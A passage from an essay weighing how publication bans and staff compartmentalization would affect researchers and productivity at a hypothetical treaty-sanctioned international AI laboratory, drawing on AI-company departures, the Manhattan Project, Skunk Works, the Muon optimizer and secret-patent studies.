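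The timing is also inconclusive, because Nolan gives DeepMind's ratio for 2023 and 2026 but not for the months just before and after the new rules. Some of the fall may have come before the rules. If publication limits drove people away, the losses should be worst in generative AI, where the limits were strictest. Zeki found that 19.2% of those who left in the previous year specialized in language and multimodal models, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But the two groups differ in size. If DeepMind hired two people for each departure throughout the year, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Rivals were also offering the most money in that field, so pay may explain some of the departures.

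Pay is a strong competing explanation. Current and former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and about shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which could become very valuable once those companies went public. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* mentions that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. The employees also described low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

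Another explanation is that DeepMind changed what its researchers worked on. Google wanted faster progress on Gemini, its main commercial model, and moved people towards it. A former engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The company reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left. One of them, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic. Stern's biologists also seemed to care at least as much about continuing their own research as about publishing it.

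DeepMind's publication rules probably pushed some people out, but they seem to have mattered less than money and the loss of freedom to choose projects. The rules were also mild. Unlike a near-total ban, a six-month delay on some papers still lets a researcher build a publication record.

People may also react more strongly to a new restriction than to one they accepted when they joined. Anthropic's employees knew that the company kept its training methods secret, and those who minded could work elsewhere. An international laboratory that recruited all its staff from scratch would similarly attract people willing to accept secrecy. If governments instead created the laboratory by taking over existing companies, they would impose a publishing ban on thousands of people who had never agreed to it.

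### Departures from OpenAI, and Apple's change of mind

A few researchers have said publicly that limits on publishing made them leave. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024. Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's policies, wrote that some publication limits were reasonable for a company but that OpenAI's had become too much. Brundage also wanted more time for research and more independence from the industry. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025. Wired reported that Cunningham had told colleagues about a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

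Other departures that seem similar were not about secrecy. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic. He complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

Two cases can't show how common such departures are. But both Brundage and Cunningham studied the effects of AI on society, and that work has little value if the public never sees it. They could also continue it elsewhere, because it doesn't require a frontier model or a huge computer. MAGIC would need people like them to check its plans and to warn governments about risks. If it banned publishing, it would probably lose these people sooner than the engineers who train its models.

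Apple is one employer that gave in to researchers' desire to publish. The company was famous for secrecy, and its AI researchers published almost nothing. In 2015, academics told Bloomberg that this was making it harder for Apple to recruit. In December 2016, Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had recently become Apple's director of AI research, announced at a major conference that Apple's researchers could now publish. The first paper followed within weeks and later won a best-paper award. In 2017, Apple started a website for its machine learning research.

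Apple probably relaxed its long-standing ban on publishing because its managers thought they were losing good candidates over it. The benefit can't be measured, because Apple has released no figures on applications or refused offers from before and after the change, and it was expanding its AI research at the same time. Apple also had an easier choice than MAGIC would, because it could publish a technique and still keep its next phone secret.

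### Would a monopoly make researchers accept a ban?

In all these cases, researchers could take their skills to a competitor. A treaty that permitted only one frontier laboratory would remove that option, which could weaken the effect of a ban in several ways.

Researchers would have less need to publish to impress other employers if no other employer did frontier work. Managers at the single laboratory could judge its staff by their actual results. Delaying publication would also be less risky. As Stern explains, science gives most of the credit to whoever publishes first, so a six-month wait can be disastrous when a rival is close to the same result. In a monopoly, fewer rivals could publish first, and a researcher whose paper came out three years late might still receive the credit.

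The laboratory would also have more bargaining power. In Stern's account, the salary a scientist can demand depends partly on what other jobs are available and how hard it would be to find another open employer. Williams describes a related model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, in which scientists want to choose their own research strategy. A firm that may overrule them has to pay *R* + (1 − *a*)*z*, where *R* is the pay that scientists could get elsewhere, 1 − *a* is the chance that the firm wants a strategy they would not have chosen, and *z* is the extra pay that compensates them for following it.

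If a researcher's best alternative job pays *R*, and *s* is the sum that would compensate them for not publishing, the laboratory has to offer at least *R* + *s*. A monopoly lowers *R* but doesn't change *s*. Suppose a researcher could earn $900,000 at a rival company and wants $100,000 to give up publishing. The laboratory has to pay $1 million. If the treaty closes the rival and the next-best job pays $300,000, the laboratory only has to pay $400,000. The researcher still wants $100,000 to give up publishing, but that is now a third of what the other job pays instead of a ninth.

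The treaty would also change less than it seems to, because frontier companies already keep many of their best methods secret. Almost no employer today lets researchers work on the most capable models and publish everything about them, and researchers who remain at the frontier have mostly accepted this.

A monopoly might not be enough to keep researchers, because they could still leave frontier AI altogether, just as recruits could while they wait for clearance. Many senior researchers own enough company shares that they don't need another job. The candidates in Sauermann and Roach's survey who would not give up publishing at any price would presumably leave whatever *R* was. Open research would also remain possible below the treaty's computing limit, and it has wealthy supporters. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) reports that Andy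 Konwinski, a founder of two AI companies, is encouraging academics to publish more openly in response to the frontier companies' growing secrecy.

A monopoly could make a publication ban more frightening to newcomers. After ten years at an ordinary company, a researcher can usually show at least some products and references from people other employers know. Ten years at MAGIC might leave no public record, and the non-compete clause would forbid similar work afterwards. The researcher would depend on one employer for promotion and pay. A student who foresees this might ask for higher starting pay or choose another subject.

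A ban on publishing would deter students more than mid-career researchers. Researchers in mid-career have spent years learning to train large models, and many would accept a ban rather than waste that skill. Students have invested less and can switch fields more easily. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that publishing a paper improved career opportunities most for students. The laboratory might at first see few resignations and conclude that the ban was harmless, and only later find that fewer talented people were entering the field.

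Higher pay could solve part of the problem. If 1,000 researchers would normally earn $500,000 each, a premium of 15–33% would cost $75 million to $165 million a year, which is small compared with what frontier companies spend on computers. A laboratory on government pay scales could not offer that premium, as Sandia found with its much smaller salaries in 2000. Even a rich laboratory would need something else for people who want recognition or public benefit more than pay. It could let safety researchers publish findings that don't reveal how to build stronger models, name the inventors of secret techniques once it releases those techniques, and give departing staff an official account of their work that other employers could trust. A firm date for releasing old results would also help if researchers believed the governments would keep to it.

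## How dividing staff into compartments affects research

Compartmentalization means that researchers who already can't publish also have fewer colleagues to learn from. Two groups may run the same failed experiment because neither knows what the other has tried. A mistake can go unnoticed for months if the people who would recognize it never see the work. Two ideas that would make a good method together may never be combined because they are in separate compartments. Only a few managers can see the whole laboratory, and they usually know less about each technique than the people who use it.

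How the laboratory divides its staff determines which of these problems is worst. If eight compartments pursue the same goal in parallel, and each has a one-in-four chance of trying a particular idea, then on average two will try it, and there is a 90% chance (1 − 0.75^8) that at least one will. An open laboratory would need only one attempt, so about 55% of the divided laboratory's experiments would be repeats. Compartments with separate subjects would repeat each other less, but then nobody could easily combine results from different subjects.

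Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples of compartments that are mostly divided by subject. One boundary separates work on new model designs from work on processing training data, although a new design may work well only with different data. They also count knowing what doesn't work as part of an algorithmic insight, so staff in a compartment would have to keep their failures secret as well as their successes.

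### How many colleagues can still talk

If a laboratory divides *n* researchers into *k* equal compartments, each researcher can talk freely to *n*/*k* − 1 of the other *n* − 1. The share of pairs who can talk freely is therefore (*n*/*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For 400 people in 8 compartments, this is 49/399, or about 12%. It is about 25% with 4 compartments and about 5% with 20.

The laboratory would lose fewer than 88% of its useful conversations, because nobody regularly talks to 399 colleagues. Suppose a researcher needs to consult 20 people, and managers have drawn the boundaries well enough that 16 of them share the researcher's compartment. The researcher then loses direct contact with the other four, a fifth of the total, but can still get written summaries from them.

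But managers can't always know in advance which contacts will be useful. The economist Christian Catalini studied a university campus in Paris where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move. Two laboratories placed near each other became about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Their scientists had been free to talk before the move, but hadn't met or hadn't found a reason to work together. A compartment boundary would prevent many such meetings, and nobody would notice the projects that never started.

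### One question at five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how their five security levels would work by following an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company. Another team has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use, and Chen wants to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

| Level | How Chen gets an answer | What a thief who took over her account could reach |
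|---|---|---|
| 1 | She messages a colleague and reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Every team's files |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| 3 | The owner of the recipe's compartment approves her request, and a researcher there writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two compartments | Her own compartment's files and the summary; repeated requests to other compartments would trigger alerts |
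| 4 | Two people must approve. Staff encrypt the summary with her compartment's keys and mark her copy so that they can trace a leak | The same, even if the thief controlled every server in her compartment |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator who can't see technical content passes on her request, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handoff point on removable media | The same; the thief would need a separate spy or break-in for every other compartment |

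From level 2 upward, Chen receives a summary instead of the recipe. The summary may be all she needs, but its writer has to guess which details matter to her. She can't spot a mistake in the recipe or suggest combining it with something her own team has discovered. At level 4, software also tags any document she writes using the summary, so the restrictions spread to her own work.

Follow-up questions would go through the same procedure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long the procedure would take, but suppose an answer takes ten minutes at level 1 and three working days at level 5. Five questions, each prompted by the previous answer, would then take less than an hour at level 1 and three weeks at level 5. Many researchers would stop asking and guess instead.

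Staff in the most sensitive compartments at level 5 might have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving to another one. They would also be barred from working in several of these compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. The strictest rules would allow no exceptions, even if a computer system failed during critical work.

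The experts consulted agreed strongly that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments. They worried most about people, such as an employee who says too much at a conference or a spy who applies for a job. They disagreed more about physical security. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most with an intelligence background thought them essential against foreign states.

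Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to have a noticeable effect on productivity at level 3 and to change how the whole organization works at levels 4 and 5. The experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or the organization's culture. Almost none of them did AI research, so their agreement on compartments is better evidence about how to stop spies than about how much research time a laboratory would lose by using compartments.

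### Groves's rules and Oppenheimer's meetings

Scientists and soldiers argued about how compartments affected research during the Manhattan Project. General Groves wrote in his memoirs that each person should know everything needed for their own job and nothing else. He believed this rule made the project faster as well as safer, because people would concentrate on their own tasks.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Manhattan Project workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that a government research committee had required strict compartmentalization since June 1940, two years before the army took over.

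In July 1943, Groves ordered officials to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, despite Oppenheimer's past links with communists, because he thought the project could not do without him. Groves's claim that compartments helped the work is somewhat more credible because he was willing to relax a security rule that got in its way.

Edward Condon, a physicist who came to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy, thought the compartmentalization rules would cut the laboratory off from the other sites it depended on. He resigned in April 1943 after a few weeks. *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory, reports that he told Oppenheimer compartmentalization meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back."

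Oppenheimer stayed and negotiated, and by June 1943 he had set the rules described in the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Anyone at Los Alamos could read a document if it would help them work better. Group leaders could grant access to particular pieces of information, and division leaders could give any cleared person general access. Nobody regulated conversation, though everyone was urged to think before speaking. The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly.

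Groves complained that the colloquium included too much discussion of the whole project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. Groves still forbade discussion of the other sites' engineering details and production schedules, although Los Alamos needed this information. He placed similar limits on allies, including the scientists at the Montreal Laboratory.

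Compartments did not prevent carelessness on the Manhattan Project. Night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty unsecured documents a week. Officials investigated more than 1,500 leaks across the project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the confirmed leaks came from carelessness or ignorance.

### A danger that nobody at the plant could see

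The physicist Richard Feynman says in *Los Alamos From Below* that the separation of sites nearly caused a disaster. Staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were learning to enrich uranium but kept measuring the samples wrongly, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. By Feynman's account, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see what they were doing. The army objected, saying it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

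At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution. They told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and believed the plant would never hold that much. Neither they nor the workers, who knew even less, knew that water slows neutrons, so that a far smaller amount of uranium in solution could start a deadly chain reaction.

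Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. An officer told him to give the plant's staff the safety rules but not the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and a colonel agreed. The plant's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned parts of the process.

Feynman told this story about thirty years later, and he enjoyed telling stories in which he outwitted the army. But it shows how a mistake can go unnoticed when staff are divided into compartments. The officers who could see both sites did not know enough physics to recognize the danger, which the physicists would have recognized at once if they had been able to see the plant.

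Groves had tried to provide a way around the barriers. He testified in 1954 that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to bypass all their superiors and telephone him. This could help with problems that staff recognized, but nobody at Oak Ridge knew there was a problem to report.

### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped persuade the American government to begin atomic research, claimed that compartments had done much greater harm. He told a Senate committee after the war that without them the United States could have had the bomb about eighteen months earlier. He thought the Americans had been slow to see that they could produce enough uranium-235, the kind used in a bomb, because the people who knew the necessary facts were in different compartments.

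Other evidence supports part of this claim by showing the kind of delay that Szilard described. British research had shown by the summer of 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. But when the physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain that August, he found that the chairman of the American uranium committee had locked the British reports in a safe without showing them to the other members. Lewis (2021) writes in *Trinity by the Numbers* that before the British shared their findings, Americans had done little or no research on how neutrons spread through a bomb.

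The figure of eighteen months is harder to support. The early American program also had little money, and the country was not yet at war. In the spring of 1941, Enrico Fermi, one of the scientists who knew the American research best, was still more interested in building a reactor than a bomb. Szilard was also not a neutral witness, since Groves distrusted him and had wanted to intern him as an enemy alien.

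Szilard's complaint is also mainly about the period before Groves took over. From 1943 onward, the date of the first bomb depended heavily on when the factories could deliver enough uranium and plutonium. If the physicists at Los Alamos had finished their calculations a few months sooner, they would still have had to wait for material. Goldberg (1995) says in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components. Compartments could therefore have slowed the physicists without delaying the bomb much. An AI laboratory would also depend on its supply of computers, but it could start using a better training method almost at once, so research delays would matter more.

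### Feynman's computing staff

In 1944, Los Alamos began using IBM punched-card machines to simulate how explosives would squeeze the bomb's plutonium core. Because of secrecy, IBM could not know where the machines were going, so it could not send anyone to install them. Instead, it identified its best repairman, who had been drafted, and the army assigned him to Los Alamos. The machines arrived a few days before he did, and in the meantime Feynman and two colleagues put them together from wiring diagrams. A project with top priority could evidently overcome this problem quickly.

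The operators were mostly young soldiers with technical training, and nobody had told them what their numbers meant. Feynman recalled that they finished three problems in nine months, then nine in the next three months, after Oppenheimer got permission for him to tell them what they were working on. He attributed the improvement entirely to telling them.

Historians at Los Alamos have confirmed that the work became much faster. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, finds that the group went from running less than one simulation a month to running 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. Lewis writes that the time for each problem fell from three months to about three weeks.

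The cause is less certain, because several things changed within a few months. New machines that could divide, and could multiply three numbers at once, came into use in November 1944. In January 1945, Feynman replaced the previous supervisor, who had been neglecting the group to experiment with the machines. The operators also began to use a different color of card for each problem, which let them run two or three problems at once on machines that had been idle.

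By Feynman's figures, output rose ninefold, from a third of a problem a month to three. Running three problems at once could account for a factor of up to three, leaving another factor of three for the new machines, better supervision and greater effort. But the operators themselves devised the colored cards used to run several problems at once, and they did so after learning what the work was for, so part of that gain may also be due to Feynman's talk.

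The timing gives Feynman some support. Archer thinks the talk probably took place in March 1945, when the group finished no simulations. By then, the new machines had been running for four months and Feynman had been in charge for about two. However, the date is uncertain, and Archer's account is not fully independent of the people who were there because it relies partly on published reminiscences of Los Alamos.

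The operators invented a faster way to correct mistakes, which they would probably not have thought of without understanding the work. Previously, when they found a mistake, they went back and repeated the calculation. According to Feynman, they noticed that an error in one card affected only nearby cards at first and then spread slowly through the deck of about fifty. They could therefore recalculate just ten cards around the mistake while the full deck kept running, and replace the bad numbers later.

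Los Alamos also had a group of about 25 people, mostly women, who did calculations on desk machines. Nobody officially told them the purpose of their work. Their leader, the mathematician Donald Flanders, sped up the work by choosing one fast calculator model for everyone and designing better forms. Managers can evidently improve some routine work without explaining its purpose.

Most AI researchers would not be kept as uninformed as the soldiers were, since even a researcher in a level 5 compartment would know what their own project was for. Feynman's account is more relevant to engineers who keep the computers running, or to staff who prepare training data. A laboratory might be tempted to tell these people nothing about the purpose of their work, and would then miss improvements they could have suggested.

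### Why some secret projects are fast

Lockheed's Skunk Works, an aircraft design shop in California, is the usual example of secret work done quickly. In 1943, it built the prototype of the XP-80 jet fighter in 143 days, more than a month ahead of its deadline. The U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, about eight months after the CIA approved it.

Skunk Works was also very small. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, its founder, built the XP-80 with 23 engineers and about a hundred shop workers. His rules for later projects called for as few people as possible, few reports and a simple system for changing drawings. Designers worked close to the people who built the aircraft, so they could settle a problem by walking over to look at it. Secrecy helped by keeping away visitors and officials who might have asked for changes, but it put few barriers between the engineers, since all 253 pairs among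 23 people can talk when they share one compartment.

Other aircraft projects suggest that secrecy was not the main reason for this speed. In 1940, North American Aviation finished the prototype of the P-51 Mustang, except for its engine, 102 days after Britain ordered the fighter, with far less secrecy than Skunk Works. Two large contractors shared the development of the US Navy's A-12 attack plane, a highly secret project. The defense secretary canceled it in 1991, when it was over budget and behind schedule and the plane had never flown. Its secrecy had also limited the number of officials who could check on its progress.

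The Skunk Works aircraft are consistent with the view that small teams with a clear goal work quickly, and that secrecy does little harm as long as it doesn't restrict what team members tell each other. A few aircraft can't prove this, especially since people remember Skunk Works more for its successes than for the projects it abandoned. Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson, complained in his memoirs that excessive secrecy made projects slower and more expensive, and wanted most classifications to expire automatically.

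An international AI laboratory could give small teams well-defined tasks, such as making one part of a training program run faster. Building a whole frontier model this way would be harder. The teams that design the model, choose its data, train it and test it for dangers depend on each other's results, and together they may include hundreds of people. If the laboratory put each team in a separate compartment, it would copy Johnson's small teams but lose the easy conversation between designers and builders that made them useful.

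### How AI companies restrict access inside

Frontier companies have begun to divide their staff. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limits who can learn about sensitive algorithms and new products. During the development of o1, its first reasoning model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. A person close to the staff told the newspaper that people at first knew either everything or nothing, but that the company later gave them access to only the parts they needed.

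Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, described similar restrictions in a blog post. The company used several Slack messaging workspaces with different permissions, and French-Owen could not describe the work to others in detail.

Anthropic's announced measures focus more on model weights. In May 2025, the company said that it required two people to approve access to the weights of its most capable models, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems storing them. Neither measure restricts researchers from discussing new training methods.

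Other frontier companies may also share research on a need-to-know basis, as level 2 requires. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say many organizations have an open culture of knowledge-sharing, so practice may vary widely even within one company.

No AI company seems to have published figures on how these rules affect research, such as the number of experiments repeated or days spent waiting for access. French-Owen's post shows why outsiders would struggle to estimate these effects. OpenAI had three or four separate prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, before it chose one to release. French-Owen attributed this to a culture in which staff start projects without asking permission, but an outsider could mistake it for duplication caused by compartments. A team of about 17 people then took the product from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks.

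The frontier companies kept releasing better models while they tightened their rules, so mild restrictions evidently do not stop progress. The restrictions may still slow it, since nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without them. Levels 4 and 5 would restrict researchers much more than OpenAI's tents did. An OpenAI employee who needed to know something could join the tent and then talk normally.

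### Openness inside a closed site

One compromise is to copy Oppenheimer's arrangement of strict controls at the fence and free discussion inside it. Researchers would keep almost all of their useful contacts inside the laboratory. They would also know about each other's failures, and someone from another team could notice their mistakes.

The laboratory would be much more exposed to a spy among its own staff. At Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall could both learn enough to describe the design of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a soldier who worked there as a machinist, also spied for the Soviet Union but could supply only rough sketches. He lacked their training as well as their access, so Groves's rule about technicians was only part of the reason.

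If a laboratory spreads its secrets evenly over eight compartments, one spy can reach an eighth of them, whereas in an open laboratory one spy could reach everything. Two spies placed at random would reach 23% on average, and three would reach 33%. This estimate overstates the protection because some secrets are worth far more than others, and a spy in the compartment with the best training recipe might not need the other seven.

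Letting staff talk freely within the laboratory's secure area would not meet RAND's level 4, under which no single insider should be able to collect a complete set of insights. It would suit a laboratory that mainly fears hackers and burglars. If a laboratory expects foreign states to recruit its staff, free discussion would leave it relying on vetting, which missed both Fuchs and Hall.

The laboratory could instead keep its compartments but let a small group of researchers work in all of them. Suppose 24 of the 400 researchers can do this, while the other 376 work in eight compartments of 47. The share of pairs who can talk would rise from 12% to 22%. More importantly, any two researchers would have colleagues in common who could notice that they were repeating each other's experiments or had ideas that might fit together. Managers with access to everything can do this too, but they have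 less time to follow the details.

The 24 people would be the most valuable targets for any spy agency. They could also give away secrets in ordinary advice, as cleared researchers could when talking to uncleared colleagues. RAND's level 5 would not allow such a group in the most sensitive compartments.

Letting scientists attend the colloquium but keeping technicians out, as Groves and Oppenheimer did, limits the number of people who know the whole plan. It also excludes people like the punched-card machine operators, who had useful ideas once somebody explained the problem to them.

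### Strict rules for weights, looser rules for ideas

A laboratory could also protect its model weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at only level 2. Two people would have to approve any access to the weights, but Chen could still get her answer by asking her manager, and researchers in different teams could still discuss most of their work over lunch. This would preserve far more conversation than protecting everything at level 4. Securing the weights would also protect some ideas, since a thief could work out some of the laboratory's techniques from them.

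Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this combination is reasonable for an organization that considers its weights more likely to be stolen. It makes less sense if rivals have plenty of computing power, because they could use a leaked recipe to train their own model without stealing the weights. A treaty limit on outsiders' computing power would make a leaked recipe less useful, but only for a time.

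The laboratory could reduce this risk by applying stricter access limits to only a few ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest such limits for techniques that are unusually easy to transfer or that will stay valuable for a long time. Staff could freely share a method that works only on the laboratory's own computers, but a short recipe that halves the cost of training any model would go into a compartment.

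Someone would have to decide whether to restrict a method before anyone knows how well it works on a large model. Security officers deciding alone would probably restrict too much, while researchers might restrict too little or try to keep their own projects out of the compartments. The laboratory could instead restrict new ideas only after tests show a large benefit. By then dozens of colleagues might know the method, but all of them would be vetted employees, and the compartment could still protect later improvements.

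## What is lost when results cannot be published

Besides using compartments to keep results from colleagues, a laboratory may ban publication, which keeps results from everyone outside it. A ban may do more harm in machine learning than in most sciences, because machine learning researchers share their work so quickly. They usually post papers online as preprints, before peer review, and often release the code too. Anyone with suitable computers can then repeat the experiment within days. Researchers who have never met can also compare their methods on shared tests called benchmarks.

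### How one training method spread

Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training program that calculates how to change a model's weights after each batch of examples. The usual optimizer, Adam, sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon treats the weights in a layer as one grid of numbers and evens out the change across it, so a few strong patterns don't dominate.

The training method Muon came from a public contest. Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released code for training a small language model and challenged others to make it more efficient. Training took 45 minutes at first, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Keller Jordan, who now works at OpenAI, developed Muon with several others. Jordan, Jin and colleagues released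 the code publicly in *Muon* (2024), and their blog post explaining the method is dated December 8, 2024. By January 2025, contestants had cut the training time to 3 minutes with Muon and many other changes.

On February 24, 2025, eleven weeks after the blog post, researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025), which showed how to use Muon on much larger models. They also released their code and trained models. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarizes the result: Muon matched the standard optimizer's performance with about 52% of the computation. Moonshot then used Muon for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. The Chinese model GLM 4.5 used it as well, according to the blogger varunneal. PyTorch, the most popular software for building AI models, now includes both Jordan's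 version and Moonshot's. DeepSeek also adopted Muon for its newest models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Outsiders also found Muon's faults. Some numbers inside large models grew too big during training, so Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the weights responsible. *Motif 3* (2026) tried this rule and found that it could shrink one shared set of weights almost to zero, faster than training could restore them. *EnergyCal* (2026) addresses another fault, sudden jumps in the error during training. Jordan's group had left open whether Muon also helps with reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and other researchers have since reported mixed results.

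A laboratory like MAGIC would have had a good reason to keep Muon secret. A developer who uses Muon needs only 52% of the computation, and so can train a model that would otherwise have taken 1.9 × 10^24 operations while staying under a legal limit of 10^24.

### What a secret laboratory would miss

A secret laboratory could have downloaded the Muon optimizer the day it came out. But if its own staff had invented Muon and could not publish it, they would have had to adapt it to large models, find its faults and fix them without outside help.

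Suppose a new method has a hidden flaw, and each team that uses it has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw in any month. If only two teams inside the laboratory use the method, they will take about ten months on average to find the flaw. If twenty outside teams use it too, the average falls to about six weeks. The 5% is invented, and outside teams with smaller computers would miss flaws that appear only in the largest models.

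Outsiders also help sort useful methods from useless ones. A mathematician told the Simons Foundation that earlier attempts to replace Adam formed a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Jordan distrusts papers about new optimizers and believes only results from the public contest, where rivals can check them. A laboratory could hold its own contests, but they would have fewer entrants. AI agents could enter too, although Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that its agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

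Companies seem to benefit when outsiders build on their research. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) studied papers published by listed American companies between 1990 and 2012. A simple comparison would mislead, because companies' best papers attract the most outside work and would probably have led to more patents anyway. Shvadron instead relied on journals grouping papers into issues more or less at random. A paper that happens to share an issue with famous authors gets more readers, whatever its quality. When this extra attention led to more follow-on research by outsiders, the company later invested more in science, did better at patenting and kept more of its researchers.

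Much of the benefit reached the companies indirectly. Their own patents cited only 7% of their papers, but cited outside research that built on another 33%. In 1986, for example, two IBM researchers discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Sixteen IBM patents cited their paper, while 563 others cited outside work that built on it. IBM is an extreme case, and all these companies could choose what to publish. But Shvadron found larger effects in young fields and at companies with the skills and patents to use what outsiders discovered. An AI laboratory would work in a young field and could apply outside discoveries with better computers than anyone else has.

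The treaty could also leave the laboratory with less published research to read. It would still allow small experiments like the one that produced Muon. But DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 49 billion parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as six times the product of these two numbers, or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. This is almost ten times MAGIC's limit, but about a hundredth of the limit in the Intelsat plan.

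MAGIC's treaty would outlaw models like DeepSeek-V4, along with the reports their developers publish. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how training often became unstable when the company used another group's design, called hyper-connections, in many layers. DeepSeek changed the design and published the solution. MAGIC's staff would have to discover most problems of this kind themselves.

### Patents kept secret in the Second World War

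The best evidence on how secrecy affects later research comes from American patents. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants, about one in 25, to keep their inventions secret. The inventions included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. The office lifted almost all the orders together in November 1945, but kept atomic research secret.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 6,353 of these secret inventions that later received patents, and used citations in other patents to measure how much work built on them. Officials had picked out important inventions, so the secret patents eventually received more citations than ordinary ones. Gross therefore compared inventions that stayed secret for long periods with those that stayed secret briefly. An inventor who applied in 1940 might have waited five years, while one who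 applied in 1945 waited only months. Gross measured each group against ordinary patents from the same year and field.

Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940. In a separate calculation, the 1945 group received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open did not show this pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused the difference. Most of the loss was in inventions that would have followed within a few years. Gross calls this a lost generation because the difference faded among later patents.

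Gross found no detectable effect for companies with government research contracts. These companies could ask permission to share a secret invention with trustworthy outsiders, such as military suppliers, and this may have protected follow-on work. But they also had the government as a customer, which could pay for further development, so sharing may not fully explain the result.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

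A 1951 law made secrecy orders a permanent peacetime power. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied inventions that officials kept secret under this law after the inventors applied for patents between 1982 and 2000.

Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the researchers looked at citations to the earlier, public patents it built on. Suppose a secret radar patent builds on a public antenna patent. Other inventors can still cite the antenna patent, but they can't learn from the radar patent what else the antenna design makes possible. If secrecy hinders research, the antenna patent should receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose successor was public.

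The main comparison covers 505 older patents whose successors stayed secret for at least three years, and 1,244 similar patents with public successors. The two groups had received equal numbers of citations before the secrecy began. During the secret period, the patents with secret successors received about 1.35 fewer citations each. De Rassenfosse and colleagues call this a 41% reduction, relative to the average of 3.31 for both groups together. The reduction is about 36% relative to the average of 3.72 for the patents with public successors. A different statistical method gives 29%.

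The gap kept growing after officials lifted the orders and reached about 2.5 citations five years later. This result is gloomier than Gross's because it suggests that later publication doesn't quickly bring outsiders back to a line of research.

The effect of secrecy on citations also depended on distance. It was not statistically significant for inventors within 500 kilometers, but it was clear for those farther away. Nearby inventors may have learned about the subject in other ways, perhaps by working on similar problems. The rules at a guarded laboratory would make such informal learning much harder.

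### How well patents stand in for AI research

These studies measure the loss to outsiders, not the slowdown for the secret's owner. An inventor under a secrecy order could keep working on the invention, and Gross found no loss in companies' citations of their own patents. The studies therefore don't show that MAGIC would be 40% slower. MAGIC would lose only the missing outside work that it could have used, and its treaty would already have forbidden some of that work.

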